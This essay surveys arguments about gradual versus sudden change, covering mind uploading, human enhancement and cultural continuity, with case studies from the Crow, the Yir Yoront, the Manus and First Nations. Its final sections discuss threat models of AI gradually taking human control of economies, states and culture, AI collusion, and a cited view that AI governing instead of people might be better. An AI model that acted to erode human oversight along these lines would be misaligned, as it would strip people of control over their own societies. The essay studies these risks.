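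He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and confident that it is the safest kind. He leans towards thinking that they would also survive sudden destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it. His reasons support taking small steps and keeping the patient conscious, and an operation lasting a few hours could do both, so they don't support a long schedule.

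Wiley and Koene object that nobody has explained why a stream of consciousness would survive a change at one speed but not another when both produce the same brain, and they suggest there may be no such stream. Wiley returned to the subject in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (2019) to answer the claim that scan-and-copy would break the stream. An unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival if people survive a general anaesthetic. But it could still be sufficient, which is all Chalmers needs to justify his preference.

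### Do new parts need time to settle in?

The philosopher Clas Weber gives the most direct reply to Wiley and Koene in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, where he points out that speed seems to matter for ordinary objects. A tree can replace its cells over many years and remain the same tree, but if all its cells were destroyed and replaced in an instant, we would say there was a new tree. Similarly, your car is still the same car after a mechanic replaces one faulty part, but not if the mechanic throws away every part and builds the same model from new ones.

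Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. Suppose one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust, and someone gathered all the dust and rebuilt the statue perfectly. Weber thinks the result would be a replica, because the old statue didn't cause the new one's condition in the right way. Replacing a brain instantly has the same fault, because the new parts produce the next state by themselves, having played no earlier role in the brain.

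Gradual replacement gives new parts time to become established. In Weber's simple model, an object has 100 parts, and each new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, about three parts are new at any moment, so established parts produce 97% of what happens next. That figure falls to 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all 100 change at once.

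The figure depends only on how the settling time compares with the length of the whole procedure:

share due to established parts = 1 − (settling time ÷ length of procedure)

If the procedure takes no longer than the settling time, the share falls to zero by the end. Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to settle in, so it is worth trying several values.

| Settling time | One-hour procedure | One day | 100 days | Five years |
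|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 98.3% | 99.93% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| One hour | 0% | 95.8% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| One day | 0% | 0% | 99% | 99.95% |

On this model a procedure can be too fast, but slowing it down soon stops helping. Unless artificial neurons take weeks to settle in, a customer gains almost nothing by choosing five years over 100 days. Weber says that artificial neurons become established by taking part in the brain's activity, so they would presumably settle in sooner in a faster brain. This again suggests that the procedure's pace should be measured relative to the speed of the mind itself.

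Weber's argument that people survive gradual replacement assumes that a person survives if her brain does, and that a brain can slowly turn from cells into silicon without ceasing to exist. He doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion, and supporters of the stricter brain view deny the second assumption. Weber accepts that his theory needs either a hidden cutoff or some cases in which there is no definite answer about whether the patient survived. He thinks the second option seems impossible mainly because we imagine such cases from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience.

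*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) describes the strong intuition that if surgeons replaced half your brain with silicon, either you would wake up afterwards or somebody else would. If Parfit is right, however, whether you survived may have no more definite an answer than whether the French Socialist Party survived its split.

That would remove much of the force of Wiley and Koene's dilemma, since borderline cases would be normal. But Weir argues that people want to live on as enhanced beings because they see survival as a deep, all-or-nothing fact, while they think it's possible because they treat survival as a matter of patterns and degrees. If the second view is correct, a slower change might preserve more of what survival consists in, but people would have less reason to care about survival than they supposed.

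### Can small steps protect what a person cares about?

Perfect replacement doesn't change a person's values, but enhancement might. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what people can now achieve, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) lists some of Agar's examples of human limits that radical enhancement would greatly exceed, including Einstein's intellect and Usain Bolt's speed. A sprinter who used a drug to run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds might be a borderline case, but one who could accelerate like a cheetah would clearly be radically enhanced.

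*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarises Agar's worry that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant. A woman who had spent twenty years learning the violin might hear nothing worth keeping in her best recording. As her old experiences came to seem insignificant, she would be more likely to forget them. Agar thinks this would effectively kill her past self. She might be delighted with the result, but he says people should base the decision on their current values, not those the enhancement would give them.

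Brennan answers that Agar has shown only that radical enhancement is dangerous when it happens all at once. Suppose a society adopts a moderate enhancement and keeps its values. After a while the new level of ability becomes normal, and a further moderate enhancement is no more threatening than the first. Many generations later, people would have abilities we would call radical, although nobody had taken a radical step.

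Even moderate changes can disturb a person's sense of self. Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, feel unlike themselves and wonder whether a new trait comes from them or from the device. Brennan replies that these patients wanted relief from their symptoms, whereas people seeking enhancement would expect to change and could prepare for it, though Brennan admits that this argument needs evidence that doesn't yet exist. Preparation might well make them more comfortable, but it wouldn't by itself preserve what they cared about before.

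Brennan also requires that an enhancement have only a moderate effect compared with the person's own baseline, which doctors would measure from about the age of two. Larger accumulated gains have to come before birth or in early childhood. Suppose "moderate" means no more than 15 IQ points above the baseline. If a woman gained 10 points every five years, each step would be moderate compared with the last, but after five steps she would be 50 points above where she started. Brennan's rule would stop her after the first step, because a second would put her 20 points above her baseline.

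Brennan's rule measures an adult's total change from the starting point, which makes sense only if many moderate changes could add up to a radical one. So Brennan doesn't rely on small steps to remove Agar's worry for a single adult. Instead, Brennan gives the larger changes to children who have hardly any values or memories to lose, so none of them has to look back on an earlier life that now seems worthless. But nobody who starts this process reaches the end of it, and Brennan concedes that most transhumanists will be disappointed.

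The violinist has a different problem if she ignores the rule and takes one small step after another. At each step she can apply Agar's test and ask whether the next change suits her present values. By the tenth step, though, nine enhancements have already shaped those values. She may approve every step and still end up with a result she would have rejected at the beginning. Small steps give her more chances to stop, but Agar's worry remains because her changed values may keep her from wanting to.

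Blackford doubts that a change of values is always a loss. People often make choices that will transform them, such as having children, joining the army or training as a doctor. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative when they teach us something we could not learn any other way and change the standards by which we judge them. We manage these choices partly because our values already include some openness to change, and few people want to keep exactly their present values forever.

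Blackford thinks radical enhancement is different because nobody has tried it. A medical student can talk to doctors, so she has some idea of the person she may become. Blackford calls this aspiration, a term he borrows from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who distinguishes it from adventure. A young American's trip to Europe to "find herself" is an adventure. Radical enhancement would be a high-risk one. He recommends approaching it through moderate enhancements, with time to reflect and decide again after each one.

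A slower change lets people learn from others who have already lived with an enhancement, which is a reason to go slowly even if speed makes no difference to identity. This is also the only argument here that clearly depends on calendar time. If a treatment tends to damage marriages after ten years, a customer can't discover this by thinking faster.

The first person to take each step would still have no one to ask. Later people could ask those who had already taken it, but they would have to remember that the step had changed these advisers, who might now be glad of things they would once have regretted. They could discount any enthusiasm and still ask useful questions, such as whether the advisers had kept their old friends.

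## Would a fast transition break cultural continuity?

People considering an enhancement can ask others who already have it what to expect, but when a whole society changes at once, there is no earlier example to learn from. The society also risks losing its languages, crafts, courts and festivals, which last only while people keep handing them on. A fast transition could be over before anyone has worked out which of them are still useful.

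### What it takes for a culture to continue

A culture continues when people hand on its practices, values and institutions, and later members can understand these and the culture's past and regard them as their own. Older people therefore have to overlap with younger ones for long enough to teach them. The institutions also have to keep working, so that a court still settles disputes and a wedding still makes two people married.

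Understanding an earlier culture isn't enough for continuity with it. Egyptologists know a good deal about ancient Egyptian religion, but no unbroken line of teachers connects them to its priests. People can regard a past as their own without approving of it. A Belgian who is ashamed of what her country did in the Congo still treats it as her country's past.

A culture can also change enormously and still continue. Few English speakers today can read *Beowulf* in the original, but people in every generation since it was written could talk to their grandparents. A chain of overlapping stages can connect two stages that have little in common, as with psychological continuity in a person.

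### Reasons to value it

In *The Normativity of Tradition* (2010), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains why people might have reason to follow a tradition. A tradition pools many people's experience over a long time, so it may contain lessons that nobody could work out alone. It also connects its members to earlier and later generations, so someone who teaches her grandchildren a language can hope that what she values will outlast her. Fast change makes pooled experience less useful, because a family's knowledge of frosts and soils is little use once nobody farms. It also threatens people's hope of handing something on, and those who lose that hope may stop looking after what they have.

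In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a more general bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. We can value a thing for being the particular thing it is, or for our special relation to it, and not only for how much value it contains. By this reasoning, the speakers of a small language might have reason to keep it even if a brain implant could give them all a language with a richer literature overnight. The bias isn't absolute (*Finding Oneself in the Other*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), so a large enough improvement could outweigh it.

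A critic can say that this turns a quirk of love into a principle. Parents wouldn't exchange their children for more charming ones, but it doesn't follow that the world would be worse if the charming ones had been born instead. Other philosophers explain the bias in more ordinary terms, and their explanation affects whether the speed of change matters. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people's attachments to the things in their lives. Breaking these attachments is painful, so on this account a fast change does more damage. If a custom fades over a century, most of the people attached to it die before it disappears, but if it vanishes in a decade, nearly all of them live to miss it.

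Sass's *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants the best overall result can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. That explanation gives no special reason to go slowly, since the world loses a historic thing on either schedule. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu's *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) turns Cohen's idea into an argument against enhancement but concludes that the idea doesn't support a sweeping objection. It might even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human traits.

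### Does the argument about one mind apply to a society?

The Uehiro Centre post on effort and enhancement extends the case for gradual change from people to civilisation. Suppose a superintelligent AI shares human values and uses its power to make life much better. The blogger thinks we might still lose some continuity if the improvement were abrupt, so achieving it gradually, with less powerful technology, might be worth more.

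But a society has no single memory or will. If a dam floods a valley and the government moves the villagers to different cities, they all keep their memories and plans, but their community is gone. Cultures also commonly outlive their members. Nobody who lived in Iceland in 1900 is still alive, but Icelandic culture is doing well.

The Icelandic case is a problem for the blogger, who started from the idea that replacing you with an equally valuable stranger would be a loss. Cultures survive because new people replace old ones. So the fact that breaking one person's chain of memories is bad doesn't show that a sharp change in a society is bad in the same way.

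The blogger's point about intentions and deliberation applies more easily to societies. A country that spends five years debating a constitution, votes on it and trains its judges has many links between its old and new arrangements. It would have few if a machine wrote the same constitution and it took effect overnight. However, these links depend on particular people, who usually disagree, so a planned reform may carry out the majority's intentions and defeat everyone else's.

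A gradual change may also benefit some people while harming others. Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 required most of the people it freed in the Caribbean to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years, unpaid for much of the week. This eased the transition for planters by prolonging forced labor for people who had good reason to want a sudden change. The system ended early, in 1838.

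An abrupt transition could still harm a society by harming members who care about what came before. How much it would harm them is partly a historical question.

### Steel axes and the stories that explained them

*Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (Sharp, 1952) describes how a useful tool could damage a culture without anyone intending it. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp had spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 with Aboriginal groups on the western side of Cape York, in northern Australia. Among the Yir Yoront, men owned the stone axes, and a woman who needed one borrowed it from a male relative. Missionaries then handed out many steel axes, including to women and young men, so some older men had to borrow from people who used to borrow from them.

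The steel axe also had no clear place in the group's totemic beliefs, in which stories about ancestral beings connected each clan with particular places, animals and objects. Sharp thought myth-makers couldn't keep up with the axe and the other new goods. He predicted that people would abandon their totemic beliefs entirely and that missionaries could then help them build a new culture.

In *Goods and Gods*, John Taylor checked Sharp's prediction decades later. He began fieldwork in 1968 at Edward River, a former mission settlement in the same region, and returned in the 1970s and in 1988. He found that adults and children could still name their main totems without hesitation and that men still owned the axes, even though missionaries had baptised about 270 people by then, which seemed to confirm Sharp's prediction.

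People had fitted the newcomers into their stories. In one myth, two brothers set fire to a large shelter full of sleeping people, and those who got out first, unburnt, became white people. Taylor thought somebody had added this part to an older story. People also didn't feel they had to explain everything themselves. They assumed Europeans had their own stories for European things. When alcohol caused trouble, they said they didn't have the story for it yet.

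Rituals changed too. People used to abandon a hut after a death, but this became impractical once the government supplied modern houses, so they developed a "house opening" ceremony that allowed another family to move in. The ceremony included dances from the old initiation ceremonies, which the settlement had last held in 1946.

Taylor believes Sharp overestimated how tightly connected the belief system was. Sharp recorded more than 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people, which suggested a scheme so complete that any major change would make it collapse. The evidence at Edward River fits a looser system, in which people could add to one story without changing the rest.

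It doesn't show that the culture came through unharmed. Taylor never found a clan list nearly as long as Sharp's and couldn't tell whether people had forgotten totems or Sharp's example was unusual. Many of the Yir Yoront lived at another settlement, 65 kilometres to the south. Edward River also had serious problems by 1988, including alcohol abuse, fights that sometimes ended in killings, and neglect of children and old people. Taylor says tradition had no remedy for these. A belief system can therefore last while its holders' lives get worse.

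### When old achievements stop being possible

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about a loss that better memories couldn't have prevented. Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow of Montana, told his biographer that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground. "After this nothing happened," he said. Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, asks what Plenty Coups could have meant, since he later farmed and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land.

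A Crow warrior won honour by acts such as striking an armed enemy with a coup stick. After the Crow moved onto a reservation in the 1880s and warfare between tribes ended, a man could still pick up the stick, but nothing he did with it would count as the same act. Lear thinks ordinary activities changed as well. Cooking a meal, for example, had been partly a way of getting people ready to hunt or fight, and it lost that purpose. The old people still remembered all of this. A surgeon might be in a similar position if machines made surgery unnecessary, because she would remember how to operate but could no longer be a good surgeon.

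In Lear's account, the Crow got through the change partly because of a dream that Plenty Coups had as a boy. The buffalo vanished in the dream, and a voice told him to learn from the chickadee, a bird that listens to others. The elders took this as advice to cooperate with the whites. The dream gave people a reason, from within their own tradition, to hope for a good life before they knew what that life would be like.

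Lear bases this on a few words that an old man spoke through an interpreter decades after the events, and he presents it as a possible meaning of those words rather than as history. The Crow had also lost most of their land, so the case doesn't show what speed alone would have done to them.

### Cultural continuity and youth suicide

The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde looked for a measurable link between a culture's continuity and the lives of its young people. They start from the idea that we protect our future partly because we think of the future person as ourselves. In their earlier interviews, 84% of about 50 actively suicidal adolescents could give no reason for regarding themselves as the same person over time. Other adolescents in psychiatric hospitals, who weren't suicidal, could always give one.

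Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), proposed that young people find it easier to keep a sense of their own continuity if the surrounding culture is continuous too. They used coroners' records from British Columbia for 1987 to 1992 to compare 196 First Nations communities. The annual suicide rate among Native people aged 15 to 24 was 108.4 per 100,000, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province. Yet 111 of the 196 communities had no youth suicides in that period.

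Chandler and Lalonde then recorded which of six markers each band had.

| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year, bands with it | Bands without it |
|---|---|---|
| A large measure of self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early action to claim traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils at band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |
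| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Bands with none of the markers had a combined rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides. *Cultural Continuity as a Protective Factor against Suicide in First Nations Youth* (Chandler and Lalonde, 2008) reports the same pattern in data from 1993 to 2000.

These large differences are based on a small number of deaths. The first study included 97 youth suicides. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing bands, so a rate of 18.2 means two deaths in five years, where the average rate would predict about twelve. Chance alone probably wouldn't produce that gap, but two more deaths would have doubled the rate, and suicides sometimes occur in clusters.

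A correlation like this also can't establish the cause. A band with experienced leaders and enough money might find it easier both to win self-government and to look after its young people. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that a third factor could explain the link, and they had to rely on whatever information government agencies collected.

The markers also measure control more directly than continuity. Running a fire service, for example, isn't a traditional practice. Self-government shows the largest difference, while a building for cultural use shows one of the smallest. Young people may do better where their community runs its own affairs, whether or not it uses that power to preserve its traditions.

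### The Manus and the case for changing everything at once

Margaret Mead thought a rapid, complete change could be easier on people than a partial one. She first visited the Manus of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, in 1928 and returned in 1953. *New Lives for Old* (1956) describes what happened in between. During the Second World War, about a million American troops passed through a base on the islands, which had 13,000 to 14,000 inhabitants. Afterwards, some 5,000 people joined a movement led by Paliau. Communities that had been enemies settled together in villages modelled on army camps, replaced their competitive economy with a cooperative one, and abandoned their old religion.

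Mead concluded that a society should move from one "whole pattern" of life to another, because customs depend on each other. If people adopt a new way of earning a living but keep marriage payments that suited the old one, young couples may have debts they can't repay.

In his critical review *Margaret Mead* (1957), Worsley found Mead's account of the Manus vivid but thin. Mead approved of Paliau's steady experiment and disliked the Noise, an apocalyptic cult that spread at the same time, yet she admitted late in the book that the cult's fervour had helped people accept the new pattern. Worsley objected that the impetus came from outside and that few communities will face some seventy visiting soldiers for each inhabitant. In a later reminiscence in Foerstel and Gilliam's *Confronting the Margaret Mead Legacy* (1994), he recalled finding Mead's book inadequate and praised a 1962 study by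 her colleague Theodore Schwartz. Mead had no comparable group that had changed piecemeal, so she couldn't show that the Manus would have done worse by changing piecemeal.

Even if Mead was right, the Manus went through a break in their culture and coped with it. They gave up a great deal, and many of them wanted to. Mead later worried about what fast change does to teaching between generations. In a lecture described in Time's *Margaret Mead Today*, she said technological change had left the young with no elders to serve as models.

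The Manus also had an example to copy. They had watched Americans organise a camp, share out supplies and treat one another more or less as equals. People going through a singularity would have no such example, unless machines designed a new way of life for them.

Sharp and Mead both assumed that a culture is a tightly connected whole, but they drew opposite lessons from this. Sharp feared that one foreign tool could bring down everything, while Mead thought it best to replace everything together. People at Edward River dropped initiation, kept their totems and found a new use for the dances, so their culture neither collapsed nor was replaced as a whole.

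### Speed, conquest and choice

In all these cases, outsiders had more power than the people whose culture was changing, which makes it hard to see what speed contributed.

| People | Pace of change | Who had control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward River | A few decades | A mission, then the state, though people adapted their own rituals | Beliefs lasted, initiation stopped, and serious social problems developed |
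| Crow | About a generation | Mostly the US government | Central practices lost their point |
| First Nations in British Columbia | Over a century | Governments, until some bands regained control | Fewer youth suicides where bands had more control |
| Manus | A few years | Foreign armies at first, then partly the islanders | A sharp break that Mead judged a success |

Who controlled the change seems to explain more here than how fast it happened. In British Columbia, the change took generations and was still disastrous, because governments outlawed religious practices, forbade languages and took away people's right to raise and educate their own children. The Manus changed fastest and, on Mead's account, did best. But writers chose these four cases because they were striking, and less dramatic cases might show something else.

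Speed can also reduce people's control over change. A society with faster technology can overwhelm a slower one, and even without an enemy, people who have a week to decide have fewer real choices than people who have ten years. Even a well-meaning superintelligence that conquered nobody might leave people little say in what changed, as did the missionaries who gave out steel axes, presumably with good intentions.

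### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably bring about a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. To illustrate, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929, and thirty former colonies become independent states within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

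If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people and institutions wouldn't speed up as much as technology, so they offer a second comparison, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They worry that people would make important decisions badly, though they don't claim that fast progress would be worse overall.

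Passing on a culture would be difficult for the same reason. If technology changed ten times as fast as usual, the 35 years between the births of a 50-year-old teacher and her 15-year-old pupil would contain 350 years' worth of change, as if a pupil today had a teacher born in the seventeenth century. She could still teach him to read or to comfort a friend, but she couldn't teach him much about earning a living. A seven-year apprenticeship would span 70 years' worth of change, so a trade might disappear before its apprentices qualified.

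This calculation assumes that the rest of life would change as fast as technology, which may be wrong. In *Enhancing Humanity* (2007), Tallis observes that decades of electronic gadgets have left love, jealousy and office politics much as they were in the 1930s. Growing up changes a person enormously, he says, but we absorb it because it is gradual and happens to everybody. A century of change in a decade wouldn't be gradual, and it wouldn't happen to everybody if only some people could afford enhancement.

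A related thought experiment slows down the observer instead. Suppose someone lived in England from 1520 to 2020 but experienced those 500 years as five. In her first year, the official religion would change several times within a few months. In her fourth, railways would arrive in January, telephones in July and aeroplanes in November. *The Renaissance FOOM*, an online essay that treats the Renaissance as an intelligence takeoff in a whole society, similarly squeezes the period from 1340 to 2020 into five "years".

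The slow observer would be bewildered, but English culture would continue around her because everyone else would be living at normal speed and teaching their children. Ordinary people might be in her position if AI systems or emulated people ran a hundred times faster than us. Those faster minds could pass on human culture among themselves, understand its past and think of it as their own, while ordinary people lost track of what it had become. If such minds can be members of a culture, this culture would have continued, even though the people left behind would have good reason to feel that theirs had not.

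### Longer lives, records and deliberate preservation

A defender of fast change can reply that people in such a transition could preserve a culture better than the Crow or the Yir Yoront could. If medicine greatly extended life, for example, more people would remember the old world and could teach others about it.

A simple model shows how much this would help. Suppose everyone in a stable population lives to the same age, and count as a witness anybody who was at least ten when the transition began. The share of the population who are witnesses at the end is:

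share = (lifespan − 10 − length of transition) ÷ lifespan

| Length of transition | Witnesses if people live to 80 | Witnesses if people live to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 75% | 87% |
| 25 years | 56% | 77% |
| 50 years | 25% | 60% |
| 100 years | none | 27% |

After a ten-year transition, three-quarters of the population would remember the old world even if people didn't live longer. The Crow elders also remembered their old world, but they no longer had occasions to do what they remembered.

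Recordings and grammar books can preserve a language in great detail, and an AI tutor could teach it to any interested child, but it would stay a hobby unless the child had someone to speak it with. House openings probably did more to preserve the old dances at Edward River than archived films would have, because people needed to perform the dances whenever somebody died.

Deliberate efforts to preserve a culture are more promising when they give people a use for what they preserve. A town might keep human judges for family disputes, or run a school in its own language, even if machines could do both jobs better. People would need time to agree on such measures, and a fast transition would leave them little. They could choose some in advance, but without knowing exactly what they'd need to protect.

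A break also needn't be permanent. Chandler and Lalonde counted efforts to rebuild a culture as well as efforts to maintain one, because governments had destroyed so much that many bands were rebuilding theirs from what was left. People could do the same after a fast transition if enough of them still wanted the old culture and had enough control over their own lives to revive it.

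## Could a slow transition lose as much as a fast one?

A slow transition could spare people the pain of losing their culture without preventing the loss. Each generation could accept a small change, and the last could be content with a way of life that the first would have refused. By then there might be nobody left who wanted the old culture back, whereas after a fast transition many people would remember it and miss it, and so might rebuild it.

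### Approving each step but not the total

Suppose children in some country spend 30 hours a week with human teachers, and every 25 years the schools hand six of those hours to machines. Adults compare the new timetable with the one they had as children, and a difference of six hours doesn't trouble them. After a century, six hours are left. The first generation would have rejected fewer than 20 hours, so they would have objected to the second change. But the adults who accepted that change had grown up with 24 hours, and 18 seemed close enough.

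Everyone approved the change proposed to them, but nobody voted on the full drop from 30 hours to 6. Their separate approvals don't amount to approval of the total because each generation measures from a different starting point.

This can happen even if nobody's values change. If people accept any difference of six hours, they would have accepted six more hours of human teaching as readily. Their approval therefore shows that the step was small, but is little evidence that it was good. In practice, values would probably shift too, since people who learned mostly from machines may see less point in human teachers. The violinist who takes one small enhancement after another has the same difficulty, though she can at least remember where she started.

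Six hours may still be enough, since the first generation could have been wrong about machines. But people can agree to every step over a century without agreeing to the result.

### Lewis and the last step

The steps in the teaching example are all alike. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, thinks that some slow changes end with a step of a different kind. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he tells of an Irishman who found that a new stove halved his fuel bill and concluded that two stoves would heat the house for nothing. Lewis thinks people make a similar mistake when they expect every gain in human power over nature to be like the one before. Power over rivers and diseases serves human purposes, but the last gain would be power over human nature, including those purposes.

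Lewis calls the people who would hold this power the Conditioners. They could give later generations whatever conscience they liked, and he asks how they would choose. Neither duty nor concern for posterity could guide them, because they would see both as things they could produce or stop producing. They would be left with their impulses. Lewis thinks they would have no grounds for preferring their kind impulses to their cruel ones, though he doesn't assume they would be wicked.

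Going slowly offers little protection here, since the fatal step might look like the familiar ones before it. But Lewis assumes that people who can explain and alter their values must stop relying on them. A mother who knows that her upbringing made her kind can still be kind, and can teach her son to be kind for that reason. People can also revise one value in light of others without suspending them all at once. Lewis would answer that only an objective moral law, which he calls the Tao, gives them a basis for doing so. Readers who doubt that such a law exists don't have to agree that the alternative is whim.

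A more modest version of his argument is more convincing. Some changes leave people unable to notice a mistake, as the anxiety drug might, and selecting embryos for contentment could do this to a whole generation.

### Hanson and cultural drift

Lewis imagined people choosing their descendants' values on purpose, whereas the economist Robin Hanson worries about values that change without anyone steering them. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) argues that today's rapid changes in norms come mostly from cultural evolution rather than from reason. People copy each other, and in the past, groups with ruinous habits tended to shrink or disappear. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that, for this process to keep working, a culture needs enough variety and selection relative to how fast its surroundings change and how fast it drifts by itself.

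Hanson thinks the modern world fails on every count. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single global elite culture. Peace and wealth keep badly adapted cultures alive. The world economy has doubled more than once every twenty years for over a century, and activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he also relies on the premise, taken from biology, that selection between cultures matters more than selection within them.

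Birth rates show how harm of this sort could build up from choices that aren't alarming on their own, such as a couple's decision to stop at one or two children. Suppose women have 1.5 children on average in a society that needs 2.1 to replace itself. Each generation will be about 71% as large as the one before, and after four generations the population will be about 26% of its original size if nobody moves in.

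Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean roughly that a culture is bad at lasting and spreading, which is different from being bad. Selection between cultures has rewarded successful conquest as well as good farming. In *Our Big Oops*, he replies that people who want their lineage to achieve anything need it to survive. That is true, but survival is only a minimum requirement, and many very different cultures could meet it.

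Critics also doubt that the process is as blind as Hanson thinks. Some of what he calls drift may be people dropping norms that made sense only when everyone was poor. Societies can also give up a harmful habit by debating it, without any of them dying out first, as many countries have begun to do with smoking. Hanson could reply that smoking harms people within a lifetime, whereas a new norm about family or religion may take centuries to show its effects.

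If he is right, slower technological change would help, because each generation's surroundings would be more like its parents'. But it wouldn't restore variety. If the whole world went through a slow transition together, people would have no other society to compare theirs with.

### Losing influence without an abrupt event

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could permanently deprive people of control over civilisation without a coup or even a sudden jump in its abilities. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less obviously, the systems can't run without human work and thought, and AI could remove that need.

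| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers receive about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it | Wages dry up, and production follows whoever still has money |
| State | Citizens pay taxes, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders | Governments live on AI profits and automate the police |
| Culture | Ideas need living people to spread them, which limits how destructive they can be | AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other |

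States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

Competition drives the process. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the result as a build-up of local, often rational delegations that can erode people's ability to set goals as well as achieve them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, adds that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output fitted human values less well.

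Life could seem to be improving for much of this time. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay prosperous but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

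If the economy, the state and culture all came to depend less on people, one might not be able to rescue another. For example, if AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares such proposals to a shell game because people expect the state to protect the economy and culture to protect the state, even though all three are weakened in the same way.

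### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Many critics expect a small group to end up with power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. It also questions how the leaders of the main governments and AI companies could lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them. It offers a guess that everyone losing power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't.

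David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. So owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee influence. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so the example is weaker evidence that humans as a whole could lose out. The difference might not matter much to most of the population, who would have little say in what their society became either way.

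*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, expects rival AI systems and widespread human ownership to keep each other in check. It finds no real argument that AIs would collude against people. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion, since companies could cut people out by competing. The post's stronger objection questions whether humans were ever in control. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* similarly questions whether present institutions are aligned enough with people to support the disempowerment argument. If they aren't, people have less influence to lose, but are also less able to protect it.

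Handing decisions to AI could also be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that an AI with the right aims might do much better. Someone who cares only about results could welcome this, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves would count it as a loss even if the AI governed well.

### What people can do with more time

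The best argument for slow change is that it gives people time to notice mistakes, argue about them and refuse the next step. Suppose an enhancement causes harm that appears after 15 years. If a new enhancement arrives every 25 years, people will know about the harm before they decide on the next one. If one arrives every five years, people will already have adopted two more and be deciding on a third.

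Kulveit and colleagues also think time helps, because societies slowly develop "cultural antibodies" against new dangers, as they have begun to do with spam and online radicalisation. Their critics go further and expect people to solve the problem of lost influence as it emerges, with help from AI. Kulveit replies that companies and governments will have shaped those AI systems, and that weaker AI will by then have changed these institutions' goals.

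In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the co-authors says the key question is whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. If local governments in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats that ruled out a settlement. The same uncertainty applies to a society of enhanced people, who might agree to limit competitive upgrades or find cleverer ways around the limits.

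In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. The Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and creative workers have recently gone on strike over AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which would preserve some of the variety that Hanson thinks we have lost. This makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička admits that the early revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also thinks that fear of an approaching singularity could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrived, so politics might change quickly even if the technology developed slowly.

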